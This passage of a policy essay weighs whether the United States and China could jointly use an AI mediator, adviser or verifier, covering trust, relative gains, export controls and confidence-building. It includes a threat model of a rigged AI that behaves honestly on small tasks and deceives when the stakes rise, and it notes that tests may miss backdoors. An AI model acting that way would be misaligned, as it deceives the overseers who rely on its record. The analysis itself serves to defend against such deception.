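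On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view. The researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions compared with 20 to 26 per cent.

A system that weights opinions by headcount wouldn't suit two governments. If one sent eight delegates and the other sent two, the larger delegation would have four times the influence.

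### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, gave each side equal influence regardless of its size. They scored a statement by its level of support on the side that liked it least. In this invented example, a simple count would choose draft A, but their method would choose draft B:

| | Support among 100 people on side 1 | Support among 20 people on side 2 | Support among all 120 | Score |
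|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 95% | 20% | 82.5% | 20% |
| Draft B | 70% | 65% | 69% | 65% |

Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, researchers worked with more than 100 civil society peacebuilders. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three sides. Each side first held its own online discussion, then about 120 people took part in a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. The researchers chose the statements that had support on every side, and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed them into short collective statements.

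The joint discussion produced five demands for world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent support on every side. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Five messages to people in the region each had at least 84 per cent support on every side. The message with the lowest support, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, was also one of the most specific.

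People resolved some of the hardest disagreements themselves. Israeli Jewish participants had said that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October 2023, and others worried that this would prevent any discussion of its causes. In a small meeting, Israelis and Palestinians agreed that "justifying" the attack meant claiming it was morally right, and that explaining what led to it was acceptable.

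The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so these results don't show that most Israelis and Palestinians would agree. There was also no comparison group, so the AI's contribution is unclear. Konya and colleagues credit it mainly with speed, since it finished in a few hours the kind of drafting that can take political negotiators months. They also warn that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements. Washington and Beijing might both support the statement "Both countries will train AI responsibly," for example, but a treaty between them would need to specify a figure.

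*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a philosophical objection to the Habermas Machine from Volpe, who argues that seeking consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests also using the machine to find exactly where the sides disagree before a vote or a negotiation. In treaty talks, it might establish that both governments accept inspections in principle and disagree only about how often to hold them.

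### Other disputes

*E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with online discussions among 128 Pashtun, Tajik and Hazara Afghans. Participants whose discussions had an AI facilitator expressed more empathy towards the other ethnic groups than those without one, according to Kyoto University (2024). The comparison group had no AI facilitator, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human facilitator would have done as well.

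*Evaluating an automated mediator for joint narratives in a conflict situation* (Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues, 2020) compared a simple automated mediator with a trained human. Pairs of participants wrote a shared story, each in their own language, and the results were about as good with either mediator.

The results for American partisans are also encouraging but limited. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had an AI assistant suggest how to word messages to one person in a divisive political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. An AI can affect the two sides differently. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who gained a more accurate picture of Republicans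 tended to feel warmer towards them, but Republicans showed no such pattern towards Democrats.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, looked at whether a mediator helps people reach a deal. They had 164 Americans play a seller arguing with a customer over a basketball shirt. An AI played the customer. The mediator was either another AI or an untrained person, and some disputes had no mediator:

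| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI did calm the sellers, whose average negative-emotion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them. However, another AI assigned these scores, and its ratings of fear and sadness barely matched human ones. The AI mediator also took 38 per cent of its opportunities to suggest a trade-off, while the human mediators took 7 per cent of theirs.

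### Knowing that an AI wrote the text

Hale and Gratch told participants only afterwards which parties had been AI, so their results probably reflect the messages rather than opinions about AI. In Tessler and colleagues' standard procedure, participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. They still endorsed the statements, but this doesn't show how much knowing this affected their ratings.

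*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* showed people a heated online argument followed by a facilitator's message, keeping the text the same and changing only whether it was attributed to an AI or a human. People rated the supposed AI lower on both warmth and competence. The penalty was much smaller among people who had already been exposed to the AI facilitator.

A lower rating doesn't necessarily change how people behave. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), labelling a discussion bot as AI made no significant difference to how many distinct arguments people raised. A delegation might likewise dislike the idea of an AI mediator but still respond to its proposals.

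### Knowing who made it

Neither Tessler and colleagues nor Hale and Gratch varied who had supposedly made the AI, so their results don't show how Chinese participants would react to a system labeled as American rather than just as "AI".

Research on peace proposals written by people suggests that who made an AI mediator could matter a great deal. *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reported that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when told that Palestinians had written it. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when it was attributed to the other side. If people react to an AI's nationality in the same way, a Chinese reader might reject a fair clause because an American model drafted it.

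A company's other business could have a similar effect. Campion (2025), in *The Multiverse of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Google, whose researchers built the Habermas Machine, also sells cloud services to the Israeli government. A Palestinian might reasonably distrust a mediator from that company, even if it had performed well in Britain. A Chinese official might also distrust Hale and Gratch's research because the US Air Force helped to fund it.

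General surveys of trust in AI would be a poor guide to whether rivals would trust the same system. Asked "How much do you trust artificial intelligence?", a Chinese respondent might think of DeepSeek and an American of ChatGPT. Both could answer "a great deal" and still refuse to use the other country's system. A better question would specify the maker, the task and the safeguards, such as "Would you accept an inspection schedule drafted by an American AI that Chinese experts had examined?"

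Researchers could separate the effects by showing people in both countries the same draft clause under four labels: a human mediator, an AI, an American AI and a Chinese AI. Comparing responses to the "human" and "AI" labels would measure the reaction to AI in general, and comparing "American AI" with "Chinese AI" would measure the reaction to the maker. Varying the clause under a single label would measure the effect of the text. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per label in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 55 per cent support.

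### Why governments may react differently

Participants in these experiments spoke for themselves, whereas a diplomat who finds a proposal fair may still have to reject it on instructions from their government. The Habermas Machine can change people's opinions within an hour, but a delegation can't change its country's position that quickly.

The participants also had little to lose. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, a seller who walked away gave up a possible bonus of at most $3. A state may face an arms race if it leaves treaty talks, or be stuck for years with a bad treaty if it accepts one. Officials would therefore examine an AI's proposal much more carefully and might forgive fewer mistakes.

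The stakes also affect what people tell the mediator. Hale and Gratch gave the mediator both sides' priorities and paid sellers according to the priorities they had stated, so the sellers had a reason to be honest. Rival governments often have a reason to exaggerate. Even the sellers' priorities shifted, and the rankings they gave afterwards matched their earlier ones only moderately. A mediator in long negotiations would have to keep asking what each side wanted.

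The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. That may be acceptable when people discuss the voting age, but a mediator between states could base a treaty on a false claim about a data centre.

### Where public opinion could matter

Public opinion matters most when a government needs support at home for an agreement. Argentina held a non-binding referendum on its 1984 treaty with Chile, and more than 80 per cent of voters approved. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it.

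A hostile minority could be enough to defeat a treaty. Maoz and colleagues found that Jewish "hawks", but not "doves", thought a proposal was relatively bad for their side when the researchers attributed it to a dovish Israeli government. If American hawks reacted the same way to a Chinese AI, a treaty could fail in the Senate even if most Americans liked its terms. Chinese leaders don't face a vote like this, but they might worry about appearing to take orders from an American machine.

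During the negotiations, the two governments could use online consultations to find out which clauses their publics would accept, and whether support falls when people learn that an AI drafted them. According to Konya and colleagues, the United Nations has run more than 60 such consultations since 2020, including one during ceasefire talks in Libya.

The peacebuilders' project also tried to make its results easier to accept. Its technical team was largely American and British, so the project made sure the team included both Israelis and Palestinians. Reviewers from both sides checked the questions, the AI's statements and the results. Participants then voted on every final statement, and the researchers counted the votes without using AI.

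Diplomats could do the same by letting the AI propose clauses, then revising and approving each one themselves. They should probably disclose its role from the start. If a newspaper revealed that role a week before the Senate voted, opponents could dismiss the whole treaty as a machine's work, and the negotiators would have to explain why they had hidden it.

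## Why both sides might still refuse

Either government could refuse to use a shared AI long before a treaty reached the Senate. It might doubt that the system was honest, or it might believe the system was honest but refuse because it could still help its rival more. Tests and inspections can reduce doubts about the system, but not a government's concern about a stronger rival.

### The argument from mutual distrust

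A pessimist could argue from four premises:

1. A state will rely on a shared AI only if it is confident enough that the system is honest.
2. Evidence from a rival adds little to that confidence.
3. Access that would reassure one state would expose the other's secrets.
4. No third party is acceptable to both states, so nobody can inspect the system on their behalf.

If all four held without exception, China and the United States would refuse each other's systems. But all four are matters of degree.

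How confident a state has to be that the system is honest depends on the task. In the earlier examples, the probability of honesty had to be above 0.5 for a mediator and above 0.9 for an arbiter.

Evidence from a rival is worthless only if the rival would have been just as likely to produce it for a rigged system. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an American system is honest. An American promise should not change that estimate, because the United States would make it either way. Publishing the weights would be better evidence. If China thinks an honest builder would publish them 90 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 45 per cent, its confidence should rise to about 89 per cent. If the system instead passes a secret test designed by Chinese experts, which an honest system would always pass and a rigged one would pass only 10 per cent of the time, China's confidence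 should rise to about 98 per cent. But that 10 per cent figure is hard to know, since every test might miss some backdoors.

How much access conflicts with secrecy also depends on the AI's role. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't woven into a state's armed forces and economy. A shared AI that did only treaty work on its own machines would meet both conditions, so a state could open it to inspectors without opening its military laboratories. But a treaty verifier reports on data centres whose records could expose a great deal, so the conflict is a stronger objection to a verifier than to a mediator.

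At least one government would have reasons to object to Switzerland, Singapore or the United Nations as a third-party custodian. The objections are strongest when one custodian controls everything. Governments would need to place much less trust in a neutral official who held only one share of a key.

The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the two governments will accept a shared arbiter soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would accept a shared adviser or mediator.

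### Answers a state can check for itself

A state doesn't have to trust the source of an answer it can check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute.

Governments could check some of a shared AI's treaty work themselves. The AI might propose an inspection schedule for 12 data centres in which every site gets four visits a year and no team has to be in two places at once. Each government could write a short program to check those conditions. If the AI reported that an American training run had used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it could list the records behind the figure, and people could add them up.

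A finding of "no breach" is harder to check, because no list of records can show that nothing is missing from it. A schedule can also meet every agreed condition and still favour one side, for example by placing most of the Chinese visits in the busiest weeks for Chinese laboratories. The program would confirm that the schedule met the conditions, but not that it was the fairest one available.

A state can still refuse a proposal it can't check, but refusing protects it less if the AI system has already leaked the state's secrets or won over its negotiators.

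### Two national systems in place of one

The earlier design with two national verifiers could also work for mediation. Each state would run its own AI and accept only what both systems endorse. The American system might draft a clause, and the Chinese system might check it for traps and propose changes. This would continue until both recommended the same text. The two states wouldn't need a neutral host, and neither could switch off the other's system.

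Requiring both systems to endorse each clause catches more flaws but also blocks more good clauses. Suppose each system misses 10 per cent of the technical flaws that would harm both countries. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent of these flaws. But if each also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good clauses, both will endorse only 81 per cent of them. In a treaty with 20 good clauses, about four would fail at the first attempt.

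A clause that harms only China is more dangerous than one that harms both states, because the American system has no reason to reject it. China would depend entirely on its own system to catch the clause, and a more capable American system might find wording whose effects the Chinese one missed. Giving each state its own system therefore protects them equally only if the two systems are about equally good.

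They also lose a mediator's main advantage, which is access to both sides' secrets. Each national system would be told only the limit its own government would accept, and would have the usual reasons to bluff about it. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model keeps one side's admissions from the other, which two systems that each report to one government could not do. The governments could still use cryptography to compare two figures, but not to discuss everything else a mediator might ask about.

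Paired systems would also produce two accounts of a disputed event. If the American system blamed China and the Chinese system blamed the United States, each government could cite its own system and might find it harder to back down. A shared AI would at least give both governments the same account to argue over.

### When an honest system helps the rival more

Now suppose that both governments are certain the shared AI is honest. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states still worry about relative gains, meaning what they gain from cooperation compared with what a rival gains. No world government protects a state, so it has to consider whether today's partner will use a larger gain against it later. Grieco put this in a formula:

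U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the difference. U is what the deal is worth to the state once it has taken the difference into account.

Suppose the United States would gain 3 from a shared AI and China would gain 6. To value the deal, the United States subtracts k times the 3-point gap from its own gain. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the United States, which accepts. If k is 1, the deal is worth nothing and the United States is indifferent. If k is above 1, it refuses, even though it would still gain 3 in absolute terms. Grieco expected k to be higher between old enemies than between allies, and higher for security than for trade.

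Honest advice could easily help one side more than the other. If American officials already had excellent AI systems and Chinese officials had weaker ones, sharing a good adviser would help China more. But it could help the United States more if American agencies had more people and computing power to act on the advice.

The two states could try to even out the gains. If China gave up 1.5 of its 6, perhaps by accepting extra inspections that the United States valued at the same amount, each would gain 4.5 and both would accept, whatever their values of k. But nobody can measure the benefit of good advice that precisely, and each government would have a reason to understate its own gain.

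Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, because two states that cooperate also gain relative to all the others. As a simplified example, suppose a state worries equally about ten rivals and makes a deal that gives it 3 and one of them 6. The other nine get nothing, so the average rival gains only 0.6, which is 2.4 less than the state does. If k is the weight the state puts on relative gains, the deal is worth 3 + 2.4k to it, so it accepts no matter how much it cares about them.

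A rivalry between only two states is the hardest case, because there is no third state for them to gain on. The United States and China aren't the only countries, but each may worry about the other far more than about anyone else. If China accounted for 80 per cent of American concern, and the countries that accounted for the rest gained nothing, W would be 4.8. The United States would then refuse only if k were above about 1.7, instead of above 1.

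Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, argued that the concern depends on how much damage a war would do. In his model, a state that gains more from cooperation can use the difference to improve its chances in a later war. The weaker state can't safely accept an unequal deal if the stronger one would lose little enough in a war to attack, but it can if war would ruin even the winner. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so by Powell's reasoning neither should refuse a useful adviser just because it helps the other a little more. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a shared AI that helped one of them build a way to disable the other's nuclear forces.

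Grieco accepted neither reply. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He finds Powell's model constructive but thinks it leaves out other important reasons for caring about relative gains. For instance, even where war is unthinkable, a state that has gained more can bargain harder next time.

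### What the restrictions of 2026 would mean for a shared AI

American decisions in 2026 gave China good reason to fear losing access to an AI system even if it works perfectly. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

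Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the company agreed to conditions such as reporting malicious activity to the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch".

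The order applied to allies as much as to China and was unrelated to any treaty. But an order with the same wording would cut off Chinese diplomats and inspectors from a shared AI running on an American company's machines. Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong, so Beijing couldn't rely on a company's promise of access. An approved copy of the weights on Chinese machines would better protect Beijing's access.

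Under the November chip controls, suppliers need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already in place can also fall under the rule if the data centre later starts providing such access, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

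A treaty system that ran on a few racks would probably stay well below that limit. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned recipients. Singapore's government would probably need a US licence to buy replacement chips if it hosted the shared AI.

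The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen. China said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Earlier that week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the chip controls. One explanation for this mixture, from Grieco's theory, is that a government can want help with a shared danger and still try to stop its rival from catching up.

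### Copying a model through its answers

The United States also has a grievance. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and a third American agency accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of industrial-scale distillation of American models (training on their outputs). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

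Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said American companies used the same technique. Beijing had made a similar accusation against American firms in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash models. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's models without permission.

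It is uncertain how much China has gained from distilling American models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times, an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Some accusations also lack public proof. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that claims that OpenAI's newest released model was copied rest largely on anonymous sources.

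Even if everyone used a shared AI as intended, its answers could be used to train another model, a practice called distillation. Reuters describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for a Chinese model. If Chinese officials asked a shared AI 20 questions every working day, they would collect 5,000 answers in about a year. Washington might therefore hesitate to share its best model, even if both sides believed it was honest.

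A verifier that could answer only "breach" or "no breach" would reveal very little, but an adviser is useful partly because it explains its reasoning, and long explanations would reveal much more. Starting from an already public model would avoid most of this problem.

### Whether any AI deal is wise

Some critics think the United States should refuse no matter what the machine is like. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that the rule of law would make American firms obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms didn't. China is also behind in leading models and chips, so a slowdown would give it time to catch up. If they are right, an honest arbiter could make matters worse for the United States,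 because it would rule accurately against both countries but only the United States would comply.

Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any change that an inspector could count. According to a note in the article, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg then edited it. They cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as a sign of China's intentions. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets. A few months earlier, China's premier had proposed a new organization for global cooperation on AI.

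The R Street Institute, another American think tank, favours talks with China but opposes binding limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China* gives two historical warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and its other members planned their navies around the limits until Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In both cases, the states that complied fell behind. The institute argues that AI is even harder to control because it has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage.

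The biological weapons case is a strong warning against relying on signatures, but that convention had no system of inspections, so it is weaker evidence about a treaty that has one. Tonnage also has a partial equivalent in AI, since the draft agreement described earlier counts the FLOP in a training run. The sceptics could answer that better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, so a fixed limit would constrain capabilities less and less over time.

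Katzke and Futerman agree with sceptics that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. But they expect a project to build superintelligence to stand out, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computation.

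They also dispute that China would cheat whenever it could. Racing to build superintelligence could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government. If those dangers are serious, each state would rather hold back, provided that the other does too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The table shows what one state gets in each case, using Katzke and Futerman's numbers:

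| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table fits their description of the game only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above 1/9, or only about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

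The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only state that holds back. If a rival with superintelligence could dominate the world, holding back alone might be worth −100 instead of 0. The state would then have to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back, which would require very good verification.

Concern about relative gains also increases the trust each state needs. If each state applied Grieco's formula to the original numbers with k = 1, racing alone would be worth 4 and holding back alone would be worth −2. A state would then have to be at least 33 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If k were above 4, racing alone would be worth more than the 10 from mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dodge and Hochberg in effect claim that China already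 sees the contest this way.

If the contest is still a trust dilemma, a shared verifier could change what a cautious government does. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent risk that China will build one if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, building looks safer. A verifier that reduced the risk of China building one to 5 per cent would make restraint the safer choice. But if China were determined to cheat, the verifier could at best give the United States an early warning.

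The disagreement is entirely about limits on AI development, and a shared AI needn't impose any. A mediator could help the two governments settle a fishing dispute without restricting what their laboratories build. The R Street Institute supports continuous dialogue and channels for managing crises, so such a mediator could fit its advice. Washington would still have to decide how capable a model to share, and Beijing would have to plan for losing access to it.

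## Low-stakes joint use as a way to build confidence

The two governments could start with tasks where a wrong answer or a sudden loss of access would do little harm. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure. The other side can observe it, either side can reverse it, and a hostile state would lose a lot by faking it.

Announcing military exercises is a well-known confidence-building measure. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. A government that planned to attack under cover of an exercise would have had to either give its rivals three weeks to prepare or arouse suspicion by announcing nothing. In 1986 the same countries lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and agreed to admit inspectors.

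### What a clean record proves

Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an American-built system is honest. If a rigged system had a one-in-ten chance of giving a false answer on each task, and Chinese experts always noticed false answers, the chance of it getting through ten tasks undetected would be 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Ten tasks without a false answer should raise China's confidence that the system is honest to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35), or about 74 per cent.

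But whoever rigged the system could have made it answer honestly until something important came up. Honest and rigged systems would then have the same clean record, so the record would tell China nothing. The table shows China's confidence in three cases:

| Clean tasks | All rigged systems cheat on one task in ten | Half cheat like this, half wait | All wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
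| 10 | 74% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 50% |

In the middle case, no number of small tasks could raise China's confidence above 67 per cent. The experts might also miss some false answers. If they noticed only half of them, 30 tasks with no false answers found would raise China's confidence in the first case from 50 per cent to 82 per cent rather than 96.

A state that had rigged the system would have to decide whether to cheat now or wait for a more important task. Let g be its gain from cheating now, G its gain from cheating on the later task, d the chance that its rival catches it now, and s the chance that the arrangement would otherwise last until the later task. Cheating now is worthwhile only if g is greater than d × s × G. If d is 0.2 and s is 0.5, the state will wait whenever G is more than ten times g, so raising the stakes in small steps would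 tempt it to cheat earlier. Better checking would give it more reason to wait. If d were 0.9, it would wait whenever G was more than about 2.2 times g.

A clean record in small tasks is better evidence about other faults, such as bad translation or accidental national bias, because these will probably appear in small tasks too if those tasks resemble the large ones. Small tasks also show whether officials answer on time, leave the approved copy of the model unchanged and admit mistakes.

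### The American and Chinese record

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the mismatch between an American delegation of technical experts and a Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials. Sun (2026) gives a more favorable Chinese account in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calling the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step".

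In November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman consider this the most significant result of otherwise modest talks (*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). According to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, some defence officials on each side had earlier suspected the other of involving AI in, or close to, nuclear launch decisions. But the statement was a weak confidence-building measure because it required neither side to give up much, and neither could observe whether the other kept to it. MacCarthy and Schonander write that each government already favoured the policy and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

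The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws. China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start a new dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

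China and the United States held AI talks during trade consultations in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the new dialogue was to meet by November.

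On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The source is *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik that quotes the speech.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That report mentions no agreement on military AI. The White House had not published its account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) covered the meeting. Bessent said in a television interview the day after the meeting that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to a Reuters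 report carried by AsiaOne.

As of 25 November, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). Public reports don't make clear whether the AI dialogue had met by then, as the White House had promised.

So far, the two governments have discussed warnings, testing practice and vocabulary. None of this involves using the same AI system.

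The incident channel could still build some confidence, because a true warning can embarrass the government that sends it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the channel would probably cover accidents such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American system caused such an accident in China, warning Beijing would mean admitting a failure that Washington might prefer to hide. Silence would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that nothing had happened or that Washington was hiding an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share.

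### How far experts would go

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both sides to meet regularly without trading concessions. The experts would compare how they test for risks such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The agenda would exclude chip controls and Chinese access to the latest American models, which Triolo calls "politically radioactive". That would rule out discussing a shared AI based on one of those models. But they favour discussing how to make open models more secure, so a small project using an open model would fit their plan better.

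*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would share some information about threats and tests. Sheehan considers trust between them unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials couldn't take China's word that it was testing for a danger, but a detailed conversation would often reveal whether its experts had thought seriously about the problem. Such a conversation fits the idea of a confidence-building measure because expertise is hard to fake. It would give the Americans confidence in China's understanding, though not in its intentions.

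Two scholars at Tsinghua University favour more joint work. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recommends starting with emergency contact points. A joint technical working group could also meet regularly to discuss testing and incident reports. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington announced its November chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

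Sun suggests pilot projects in areas such as disaster management and infectious disease forecasting, which come closer to joint use of an AI system. He also thinks AI could help with conflict mediation, but doesn't propose that the two countries share a system for it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposed dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Their version would include joint reviews after AI incidents, which could help each side tell an accident from an attack.

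Even modest plans like these need capable agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results. Some of the same staff could later check a shared AI's work. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a proposal that the United States plan ahead to keep later cooperation possible. Small joint projects could help by giving officials practice.

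The talks could also be used for spying. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument too, and may say less in the talks as a result.

### Joint tasks in rising order of stakes

The safest start would be to have the system translate terms that both governments have already agreed on, because the text would reveal nothing new to either of them. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security", so an English translation has to show whether a clause concerns accidents, attacks or both. "Super intelligence" is also awkward to translate, because the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, while researchers usually mean AI far more capable than people. Both governments have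 staff who could check every line, so they would soon learn whether the system's choices tended to favor one side.

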